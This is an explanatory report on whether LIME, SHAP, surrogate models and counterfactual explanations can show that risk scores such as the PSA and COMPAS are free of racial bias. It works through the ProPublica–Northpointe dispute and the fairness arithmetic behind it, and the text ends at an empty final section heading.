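# Whether explanations of risk scores can show that people are treated fairly

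## Risk scores, explanation tools and the meanings of discrimination

A risk assessment tool estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date, be arrested again or commit another crime. Courts, prisons and parole boards in the United States consult these scores when they decide whom to release, how closely to supervise someone and who gets a place in a program. The best-known tool is COMPAS, a commercial product, largely because of a dispute over whether it treats Black defendants unfairly. The subject extends beyond COMPAS. California's legislature passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment, but the state's voters rejected it in 2020.

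Some risk scores come from short points tables that anyone can check by hand. Others come from models that are complicated or whose owners keep the formula secret, so an outsider can't tell why one person scored 8 and another scored 3. Post-hoc explanation methods try to explain a model's output after the fact without reading the model's own rule, typically by feeding it many inputs and recording the outputs. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, list the facts about a person that pushed the score up or down. If the list includes prior arrests and age but not race, a judge or vendor may well conclude that race had nothing to do with the score. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how the explanation method works and on what "discrimination" means, since people use the word in at least three ways.

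### From a person's record to a decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial, shows clearly how a risk score works because its whole formula is public. The tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) use nine facts about a person, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. They predict three outcomes during pretrial release: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense.

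For example, a 21-year-old on a nonviolent charge might have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. On the new-arrest scale, being 22 or younger adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the misdemeanor 1 and the missed date 1. The total of 7 points converts to a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. The same record yields 4 points for failure to appear (a score of 4) and 2 points for violence, below the 4 needed for the "violence flag".

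The new-arrest score predicts arrest, including arrest by citation, whether or not it leads to a conviction. Someone whose crime goes undetected therefore counts as a success, while an innocent person whom police arrest counts as a failure. Every measure of accuracy or error for such a tool compares its predictions with arrests rather than with crimes committed.

A sample COMPAS report from Northpointe, the company that developed the tool and was later renamed equivant, shows scores from 1 to 10 for violence, recidivism and failure to appear, next to a profile of "needs" such as substance abuse. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* disputes a description of the risk model as having 137 inputs, saying that most of those questionnaire items measure needs and are not used to predict risk. So a person who has the questionnaire cannot tell from it which answers count toward the risk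 score.

Courts differ widely in how they use risk scores to make decisions. Those that adopt the PSA are supposed to draw up a local grid first, which assigns each pair of scores a presumptive level of release, from no extra conditions up to regular monitoring. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a judge uses the grid only after deciding to release the person, and the grid does not include detention. The judge should also weigh the charge, what the lawyers and any victims say, and circumstances such as work and housing. Many places add special guidance for serious violent charges, because a person with no criminal history scores very low on the PSA whatever the new charge. California Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2020), which accompanies a different pretrial tool, the ORAS PAT, gives the score a wider role. If the law permits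 detention, the judge may consider the score when choosing between release and detention.

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) covers two risk tools used at sentencing, one that can spare people prison and another that can lengthen their time there. The first applies to certain people convicted of larceny, fraud or drug felonies for whom the state's guidelines recommend incarceration. It recommends an alternative, such as probation or treatment, for those with lower risk scores. In fiscal year 2025 it did so for 49 percent of 4,225 people, and judges imposed an alternative on just under half of the people it recommended for one. The second tool applies to sex offenses. A score of 28 to 33 raises the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50 percent, 34 to 43 raises it by 100 percent, and 44 or more raises it by 300 percent, so a range ending at five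 years would end at seven and a half, ten or twenty. The bottom and midpoint of the range do not change, and the judge may still depart from it.

Federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN. It combines 15 factors to sort people into minimum, low, medium and high risk, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office. Time credits can move a person sooner into supervised release, home confinement or a reentry center, but people at medium or high risk must petition the warden before their credits count.

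Parole boards also have discretion, but under New York's rules the board "shall be guided by" risk and needs scores. If it denies release despite those scores, it must name the scale it is departing from and give an individualized reason. In *Green v Towns* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2024), a trial judge ordered a new hearing partly because the board had acknowledged a woman's low COMPAS scores but departed from them without explanation.

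In all these settings, a person or a local policy determines how the score affects the decision. Even good evidence about how a tool computed a score is therefore incomplete evidence about the decision.

### Three meanings of "not biased"

In its narrowest sense, "the tool is not biased" means that the tool makes no direct use of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A model uses an attribute directly if it takes the attribute as an input and its output changes with it. The foundation behind the PSA, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, made this kind of claim in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), saying that the tool relies only on its nine factors and that these do not include race, ethnicity or geography. Anyone can confirm this from the points tables, which have no row for race. PATTERN does use sex directly. According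 to GAO, it has separate models for women and men, with different cut points between risk levels, because risk factors differ between the two. Direct use can therefore be open and deliberate, and people can defend it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) notes that, in law, showing that a protected attribute influenced a decision does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since there may be a justification.

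A second, more demanding claim is that the tool does not rely on proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about a protected attribute. Arrest counts can be a proxy for race if police patrol one neighborhood far more heavily than the rest of the city and most people who live there belong to one racial group. Someone in that neighborhood may have three arrests while someone who behaves the same way elsewhere has none. A tool that counts arrests will score them differently, even though race is not one of its inputs.

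The claim that a tool is free of proxies for race is hard to make precise, because almost any fact about someone's life correlates to some degree with race. For example, prior arrests might predict new arrests within each group, Black defendants and white defendants, and the average number of prior arrests might also differ between the groups. Whether a tool that counts arrests then relies on a proxy depends on why the averages differ and whether the tool should be allowed to act on that difference. Examining the formula will not settle either question. Anyone who claims that a tool is free of proxies should at least say which inputs are under suspicion and how they were checked.

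The third claim concerns outcome disparity, meaning a difference between groups in scores, decisions or error rates. Checking it requires a record, broken down by group, of how the tool rated people and what they did afterwards. The tool's inputs are irrelevant here. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a tool rates people as high or low risk, and researchers follow 1,000 released people in each of two groups.

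| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Rated high risk and reoffended | 300 | 150 |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Rated low risk and reoffended | 100 | 150 |

The false positive rate is the share rated high risk among people who did not reoffend. It is 33 percent in Group A (200 of 600) and 14 percent in Group B (100 of 700). The false negative rate is the share rated low risk among people who did reoffend. It is 25 percent in Group A (100 of 400) and 50 percent in Group B (150 of 300). A cruder measure is the ratio of the two groups' high-risk rates. The tool rates half of Group A and a quarter of Group B as high risk, so the ratio is 2. The ratio can be calculated without checking who reoffended, so it contains no information about whether the ratings were right.

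A risk score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. The invented tool is exactly calibrated, because 60 percent of people rated high and 20 percent of people rated low reoffend in both groups. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, calls it overprediction when members of a group reoffend less than their scores imply, and underprediction when they reoffend more.

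A defender of this tool can truthfully say that a high rating means the same thing in both groups, while a critic can truthfully say that people in Group A who did not reoffend were more than twice as likely as their counterparts in Group B to have been rated high-risk. These claims conflict because the groups reoffended at different rates, 40 percent in Group A and 30 percent in Group B. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) count more than 21 formal definitions of fairness and sort most of them into three families. Independence requires ratings that are unrelated to group, separation requires equal error rates, and sufficiency requires, roughly, calibration. No single model can satisfy all three unless it predicts perfectly or is trivial. A claim of "no disparity" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

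### How LIME explains one prediction

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The method is "model-agnostic" because it needs only to send inputs to a model and collect the outputs, and "local" because it aims to describe the model's behavior around one case.

Say that a person has received a score of 70 out of 100. LIME first rewrites the person's record as a list of components that are either on or off, such as "has a pending charge". It then makes a large number of altered copies of the record by switching off a random selection of components, and it sends every copy to the model to obtain a score. Each copy receives a weight according to its closeness to the real record, so that copies with one small change count for a lot and copies with many changes count for little. Finally LIME fits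 a simple formula to these scores, one that just adds up a coefficient for each component that is on. The coefficients are the explanation. LIME chooses the formula g that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's score for an altered copy z, g(z′) is the simple formula's score for the same copy written in on/off form, and π(z) is the closeness weight. The sum runs over all the copies. It squares each error, so a miss of 10 points counts as 100 before weighting, 90 on a near copy with weight 0.9, and 10 on a distant copy with weight 0.1. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and his coauthors cap the number of components at K by setting the penalty to zero up to K and to infinity beyond it.

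The cap keeps the explanation short enough to read. It also leaves out the input ranked K + 1, even though the model uses it.

How far the coefficients can be trusted depends on fidelity, which is how often the explanation's predictions match the model's or, for numerical scores, how close they are. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish local from global fidelity. A formula that matches the model closely around one defendant may be far off for another, and inputs that matter across the whole population may not matter near a particular case. If the model's scores vary sharply even among very similar people, there may be no simple additive formula that is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the match on the altered copies and showing the user the result. Drawing the copies at random adds some uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) takes as its starting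 point in examining when to rely on LIME.

### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP is based on Lloyd Shapley's method in game theory for working out how much each player deserves of what a group earns together. The players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply this method to predictions, treating the inputs as the players and the score as the earnings.

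Suppose the baseline score, before anything is known about a person, is 20. The score would be 50 with the person's prior arrests alone and 30 with youth alone, and it is 70 with both. If arrests are counted first, they add 30 points and youth then adds 20. If youth is counted first, it adds 10 and arrests then add 40. Averaging the two orders gives arrests 35 points and youth 15, which add up to the 50 points between the baseline and the final score. Arrests alone add 30 points and youth alone adds 10, so the other 10 arise only from the combination, and the method splits them equally between the two.

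For any number of inputs n, the contribution of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two inputs it is always one half, as in the example.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up the contributions of inputs, only the Shapley division has three properties. The contributions and the baseline sum to the score, an absent input receives zero, and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. LIME also produces a sum of contributions, but its usual weights do not reproduce the Shapley division, so it lacks at least one of these properties.

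The uniqueness result does not by itself settle which explanation is right, because it depends on what "the score with prior arrests alone" means. Most models cannot produce a score from one input, so SHAP uses averages. Lundberg and Lee define the score with arrests alone as the average score among people who have the same arrests. To simplify the calculation, they also allow an approximation that takes the remaining inputs from the whole dataset, as if inputs were unrelated to one another.

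The choice between the two versions of SHAP can matter a lot for race. Suppose a model receives each person's race but its formula gives race no weight. Under the approximation, race gets a contribution of exactly zero, because the model doesn't use it directly. Under the original definition, race may get a nonzero contribution for the same person, because arrest records can act as a proxy for race. If those records differ by race, the average score among people of one race can differ from the overall average.

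SHAP values also depend on the comparison population, even when the risk tool stays the same. In a points table where a pending charge adds 3 points, and where the approximation applies, SHAP multiplies those points by the difference between the person's value and the comparison group's average. If 40 percent of the group have a pending charge, having one contributes 3 × 0.6, or 1.8 points. If 90 percent have one, it contributes 3 × 0.1, or 0.3 points.

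The number of sets S doubles with every input, reaching 32,768 for a tool with 15 inputs, so software often estimates the values from a sample of these sets. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, does this with a weighted regression much like LIME's, using weights they derived to recover the Shapley division.

### Surrogate models and counterfactual explanations

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that an analyst trains to imitate a complex one and then reads in its place. Because it is trained on the complex model's output, a surrogate can be an excellent imitation of a model that predicts badly. LIME builds a small surrogate for each case, while a global surrogate is meant to cover everyone. Surrogates are usually judged by fidelity, which is how closely they match the original, but a single overall figure can hide differences between groups. If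 a surrogate matches the original for 90 percent of people, and one group makes up 10 percent of the population, all the mismatches could be in that group. Datta and colleagues report that critics of post-hoc methods have a more basic objection, which is that an explanation completely faithful to the black box would have to be equal to it. Those critics would rather use an interpretable model, simple enough to read directly, from the start.

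A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. For example, the 21-year-old's new-arrest score on the PSA would fall from 5 to 3 without the pending charge, and from 5 to 4 at age 23. Wachter and colleagues propose giving people these explanations because they can be understood without knowing how a model works internally and may show what to contest or change. To find one, a computer searches for an altered record that reaches the desired score while staying as close as possible to the real record. Their measure of closeness favors changing only a few inputs. Unlike a coefficient from LIME, a counterfactual explanation describes the model itself, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered record. But there are usually many possible counterfactual explanations, and the one a person receives depends on how the search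 defines "close".

### From a missing word to a claim about race

People look to explanations for evidence of fair treatment. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* mentions fairness among the properties that explanations can help establish in a model. The same hope has a longer history in credit law. US lenders must give reasons when they turn down an applicant, and Datta and colleagues note that regulations justify these notices as a way to prevent discrimination. Applied to risk scores, the reasoning is that if the explanation does not name race, the decision did not depend on race.

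The second half of that sentence follows from the first only if the explanation is faithful to the model in this person's case, the list includes everything the model used, and whoever acted on the score did not bring race back in. "Did not depend on race" also has to mean no direct use of race. If it means no proxies, a list headed by prior arrests leaves the question open, because prior arrests may be a proxy. If it means no disparity, an explanation of one person's score is the wrong kind of evidence, because a false positive rate describes a group and can be calculated only from outcomes that the explanation does not contain.

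Counterfactuals show the weakness in the first step especially clearly. Suppose a model would have given a person a lower score if the person had had either one fewer arrest or a different race. A search that treats the arrest as the smaller change will return only the arrest. If it had returned race, that would have been evidence that the model treated this person differently because of race. But Wachter and colleagues state that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the result depended. They doubt that any kind of explanation of individual decisions is much use for enforcing fairness, and they expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias.

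An explanation can show that a score makes no direct use of race when it gives the complete formula, as the PSA's points tables do, and the formula does not include race.

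## The COMPAS dispute in Broward County, Florida

COMPAS has no public points table like the PSA's, so people outside Northpointe, the company that developed it, cannot check whether the formula includes race. In 2016 the nonprofit news organization ProPublica instead compared the scores of thousands of people in Broward County with what those people did afterwards. Its story, *Machine Bias*, concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected the conclusion. It told the reporters that the formula includes factors such as education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret. Two arguments followed, one about COMPAS's error rates and the other about what the formula contains.

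### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who had been awaiting trial, because Broward mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. They then matched these people to court records up to April 1, 2016, by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.

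A person counted as reoffending if police arrested them within two years for a new offense that led to a jail booking. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not count. The two-year limit came from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica merged medium and high into one "higher risk" category because, according to the same guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. The results below cover the 6,150 Black and white defendants with two full years of records.

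| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have received a low-risk score.

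### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. *Response to ProPublica*, a summary on equivant's website, says that Northpointe reanalyzed ProPublica's data and "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias.

ProPublica had started with people who did not reoffend and asked how COMPAS had rated them. In its main argument, Northpointe started with the people COMPAS had rated higher risk and asked what share of them reoffended, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, or PPV. On ProPublica's own counts, the PPV was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so a higher-risk label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants. Among defendants rated low risk, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants reoffended, so a low rating was wrong more often for Black defendants. Any miscalibration was therefore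 small, and it made Black defendants look a little safer than they turned out to be.

Northpointe also argued that the scores rank people about equally well in both groups, and ProPublica's figures support this too. In its analysis, the person in a pair who reoffended had the higher COMPAS score about 62 percent of the time for each race.

Some of the company's other objections were weaker. It argued that counting medium scores as higher risk had inflated the false positive rate, but ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the disparity grows if only high scores count. The false positive rates are then 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a ratio of about three to one.

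ProPublica made a mistake of its own in the same reply. It cited likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk rating raises the odds that someone reoffends. The rating multiplies the odds by 1.61 for Black defendants and by 2.23 for white defendants, so it carries less information about Black defendants, which is a fair criticism of the tool. But ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite, with 59 percent of higher-scoring white defendants reoffending and 63 percent of higher-scoring Black defendants. Black defendants in the data began with higher odds of reoffending, 1.06 to 1 against 0.65 to 1, and their odds remained higher even after applying the smaller multiplier.

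Hamilton (2019) studied the exchange as a contest between ways of arguing and listed each side's choice of which error to measure as one of that side's strategies.

### Why both sets of figures are right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, and let N be the size of the group. Then pN people reoffend, and the tool rates pN × (1 − FNR) of them high, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every one of those correct high ratings there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

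FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If 60 percent of people with a high rating reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses 35 percent of reoffenders in both, the second factor is 0.4/0.6 and the third is 0.65. In Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so the first factor is 0.51/0.49 for Black defendants and 0.39/0.61 for white defendants. Multiplying the three factors gives false positive rates of 45 percent and 28 percent, respectively. The difference in p alone produces this 17-point gap. The real gap was 21 points because the real false negative rates also differed.

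A designer could equalize the error rates instead, but PPV would then differ between the groups. Suppose the tool had a false positive rate of 32 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent in both groups, which is close to its overall performance. A Black defendant rated high would then have a 67 percent chance of reoffending, and a white defendant rated high would have a 56 percent chance. One way to equalize the error rates is to set a different cutoff for each race, but that would use race directly.

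Chouldechova checked the COMPAS scores against these definitions. They were approximately calibrated, and their PPV was about equal across races at cutoffs of 4 and above. The error rates differed by race across the whole range of cutoffs, so no longer counting medium scores as high risk would not have removed the disparity.

The disparity can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If those penalties are 100 days in jail and none, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended spend an average of 45 days in jail, compared with 23 for white defendants who would not have reoffended. Where a high score brings extra help instead of detention, the same gap might benefit Black defendants. She argues that fairness is a social and ethical concept that cannot be defined statistically.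 The value of p is also open to challenge because it is based on arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, it would overstate the difference in behavior.

### What a list of inputs would have shown

If Northpointe had run LIME or SHAP on every defendant's score in Broward County and handed over the results, a Black man with a score of 7 might have learned that prior arrests and youth raised his score and that steady work lowered it. He could have received the same list from a tool with equal error rates or from one with the unequal rates ProPublica reported, because the list contains no data on outcomes. The list also wouldn't have helped anyone choose between equal error rates and equal PPV.

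A simple rule with no secrecy can also have unequal error rates. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. A person's age fully explains each prediction, but the false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants and the false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. This happened because Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants.

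Rudin and colleagues use the example to challenge ProPublica, arguing that if the gap in error rates proves that COMPAS is unfair, then a rule that looks only at age is unfair too. ProPublica could accept that conclusion, and some people would. Age alone also does not explain the whole gap, because the age rule produces one only about half as large as ProPublica measured. However, Rudin and colleagues point out that a published interpretable model using age and prior offenses has a disparity as large as that of COMPAS.

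### Reading race into the formula

ProPublica also claimed that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than similar white defendants. To support this, the reporters fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each of several factors changed the odds of a medium or high score. The factors were race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offenses, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person went on to reoffend. In the general recidivism model, which covered 6,172 people, being Black instead of white multiplied the odds of a medium or high score by 1.61.

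ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. That figure applies to one kind of person, a man between 25 and 45 on a felony charge who has no priors and does not reoffend. In the regression, his chance of a higher score is 17.9 percent if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is Black, which is 45 percent higher. For someone whose chance would be 60 percent if white, the same coefficient gives 71 percent if Black, which is 18 percent higher.

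This regression is a surrogate model that ProPublica used to investigate how COMPAS treats race. Its estimate for race could be misleading if it omits an input that COMPAS uses. For example, suppose a score adds 2 points for being out of work and ignores race, in a county where 60 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants are out of work. An analyst who has data on race but not on work will find that being Black adds 0.6 points on average. The analyst would be wrong to conclude from this that the score uses race directly. Some input may be acting as a proxy for race, but the analyst can't tell which one or whether the tool should be using it.

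In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained a more flexible surrogate to imitate the COMPAS scores and a second model, of the same type and on the same people, to predict who reoffended. Both models add up a separate curve for each input, so the researchers could subtract one model's curve from the other's. The two models treated prior offenses almost identically but differed on race. The surrogate assigned Black defendants higher risk, and white defendants lower risk, than the outcomes supported. It also overestimated the risk for women and underestimated it for 18- and 19-year-olds.

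The method had worked well on tools whose inputs Tan and colleagues knew. One was a simple score for New York police stops, which adds 3 points for one observation and 1 point for each of two others. The method recovered these points and gave zero to everything else. A Chicago police score was a harder test. The researchers had 16 facts about each person, and the police said they used 8 of them. The imitation model gave no importance to the other 8, which included race and sex, even though some of those would have helped to predict the outcome.

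The imitation model reproduced COMPAS scores poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on a 10-point scale, enough to move someone from low to medium risk. More complex models did no better, and adding 3,000 people to the training data hardly helped. Tan and colleagues then tested for missing inputs. If COMPAS relies on a predictor of reoffending that the researchers lack, the imitation model and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a small positive correlation for COMPAS, between 0.10 and 0.13, compared with close to zero for the other tools they tested. The researchers concluded that ProPublica's data probably lack key inputs, which leaves their own result on race open to the same doubt as ProPublica's.

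### The age curve

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), the journal version of the Duke University study by Rudin, Wang and Coker, argues that an explanation can also misjudge the role of race when it has the right input but handles it badly. Northpointe's guide presents the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, each combining questionnaire items on a subject such as work and education. If the guide were right, the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, would fall along a straight line. In the Broward data, the lowest scores followed a bent line for both the general and violence scores. On the general score, each extra year of age lowers the raw score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.033 from there to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

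ProPublica's regression had only three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. (The 2018 version of the study wrongly said that ProPublica had used a straight line for age.) The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. On Rudin's curve, a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old because of age alone, but the regression puts both in the middle band and treats them as the same age. If Black defendants within a band are younger on average than white defendants, the regression will attribute part of the effect of youth to race.

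Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Adding race barely improved the predictions. In their linear model of the general score, the typical error fell from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are taken into account.

This test could miss a sizable effect of race, because a factor can shift many people's scores without improving the overall fit by much. Suppose that race added a fixed amount to the scores of half the people and was unrelated to the other inputs. A drop in error from 0.573 to 0.562 would then imply that the amount was about 0.22 points, the same difference that four years of age makes for a young defendant. The calculation is rough, and the shift might come from facts correlated with race instead of race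 itself. The study lacked the 12 items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse, and Rudin and colleagues expected both subjects to be highly correlated with race. They do not claim to have recovered the formula, and they accept that COMPAS might depend heavily on signs of poverty. They do establish that ProPublica's coefficient cannot show that the formula uses race, since a model without race predicts the scores almost as well.

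They apply the same criticism to the other outside reconstructions. They write that Tan and colleagues probably chose the right type of model but had too few of the inputs. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, had the same gaps in their data and used only linear models, which cannot capture a nonlinear effect of age.

### Northpointe and others answer Rudin's group

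Two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, published a response. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes its main points and replies to them. Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the guide "clearly informal" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin's group took this as almost confirming that the score depends nonlinearly on age, and objected that practitioners could hardly be expected to read an equation as informal.

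Northpointe's response was more damaging to the 2020 study's finding on criminal history. The study had found that the scores seemed to depend only weakly on a person's record, which surprised Rudin and colleagues. Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the study had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues redid the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship with criminal history began to appear, and they now thought that cleaner data might reveal it fully. Their original explanation of COMPAS had probably missed a real dependence because they counted charges, and they learned of the mistake from the company that held the formula.

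Northpointe also said that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin's group replied that the person being scored does not have this access, and cited the notice that Wisconsin's highest court required in reports containing COMPAS scores. That notice tells judges that the company has kept the weighting of factors secret. According to the group, the company was trying by 2020 to make its model public under patent.

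Rudin and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's use of examples. The story paired photographs of Black and white defendants, where the white defendant had a similar or worse record but a much lower score. Such a pair resembles a counterfactual explanation in which only race changes, but the two people may also differ in facts that the reporters did not have, and the records may contain errors. In one pair, ProPublica listed three drunk-driving offenses for a white man with a score of 1. Rudin's group searched the court database and found only two cases with such charges, both on the same day.

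Errors in the records also affect fairness, and neither PPV nor the false positive rate captures this. Rudin's group describes Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whom a parole board turned down after someone entered wrong information into his COMPAS assessment. He found the error only afterwards, and knowing about it did not help him because he could not show how much it had changed his score. A faithful explanation of his score might have shown this, and it would have been useful to him whatever it revealed about race.

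Chouldechova, who had worked out the arithmetic of the original dispute, disagreed with Rudin and colleagues about priorities. Her commentary, *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, describes them as wanting to put transparency ahead of other kinds of fairness. By their account, she argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to find in a simple model than in a black box. She pointed to studies that had found unfairness in a health-care algorithm and in commercial face-analysis software by using very simple statistics on results. Rudin and colleagues answered that a readable model would often make such bias easier to spot, and that ProPublica might never have written its story if the formula had been known and had contained only age and criminal history. The age rule supports Chouldechova on this point, because anyone can read it in full, yet the 10-point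 gap appeared only when researchers sorted its errors by race.

*The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same Broward data to compare how accurate COMPAS was for Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants and what results it produced for them, and reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanics. In ProPublica's regression, Hispanic defendants had lower odds of a higher score than similar white defendants. The two results are compatible because a group can receive lower scores than otherwise similar people and still fare worse when researchers compare the scores with later outcomes.

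All of these studies describe one county in 2013 and 2014. Northpointe converts raw scores to the 1-to-10 scale by comparing them with those of a local population, so the same record can produce a different score elsewhere. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail that had last tested the tool in 2020, argues that such tools need continual retesting because the people they assess change over time.

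## Risk models that make no direct use of race

Explanation methods work well when a model uses race directly and its builder has not tried to hide it. Suppose a risk tool adds up points for various facts about a person, including 10 points for belonging to one of two equally large racial groups. LIME gives race a coefficient of about 10. SHAP, in its common form, assigns race 5 points for members of that group and minus 5 for everyone else. A judge could see from either explanation that the tool treats people differently because of race.

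*FairLay-ML* (2023) gives an example from bank data in which a logistic regression gave heavy weight to age. In the case shown, LIME ranked age second among the influences on the result. Another model in the paper put people from certain countries at a disadvantage. The connection with race came from a histogram of the data, which showed that native country can strongly indicate a person's race.

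A large contribution from race is a good reason to suspect that a model uses race directly. But it is a mistake to read a contribution of zero as evidence of fair treatment.

### Two explanations of one rating

A hypothetical model rates everyone with a prior arrest high risk and everyone else low risk. It receives each person's race but does not use it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
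| Prior arrest, rated high risk | 600 | 300 |
| No prior arrest, rated low risk | 400 | 700 |

The model rates members of Group A as high risk twice as often as members of Group B. Yet changing the race entry in any of the 2,000 records would not change the rating.

If a high rating counts as 1 and a low rating as 0, the average rating is 0.45. A member of Group A who has a prior arrest is rated high, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.55 between race and arrests. When only one of the two facts is known, SHAP can fill in the other from anyone in the population or only from people who share the known fact.

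| | Filled in independently | Filled in from people who share the known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rating, nothing known | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Expected rating, race known | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Expected rating, prior arrest known | 1 | 1 |
| Rating, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Contribution of race** | **0** | **0.075** |
| **Contribution of arrests** | **0.55** | **0.475** |

With independent filling, race adds nothing whether it comes before or after the arrest, so its contribution is 0 and the arrest's is the full 0.55. With the other method, learning that the person belongs to Group A raises the expected rating from 0.45 to 0.60, because 60 percent of that group have a prior arrest. Race therefore adds 0.15 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.075. The arrest adds 0.55 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, an average of 0.475.

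Researchers call the first kind of value interventional and the second kind conditional or observational. Lundberg and Lee's original definition is conditional, but their interventional approximation became more common. A zero for race in a SHAP report is therefore probably an interventional value, which would still be zero if Group A's high-risk rate were ten times Group B's.

The conditional value of 0.075 is also a poor measure of the disparity. Suppose the model had eight more inputs, each a fact that is true of exactly the people with a prior arrest, such as having a booking photograph. Race would add 0.15 only when it came first among the ten inputs, so its conditional value would fall to 0.015, although every rating stayed the same.

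### True to the model or true to the data

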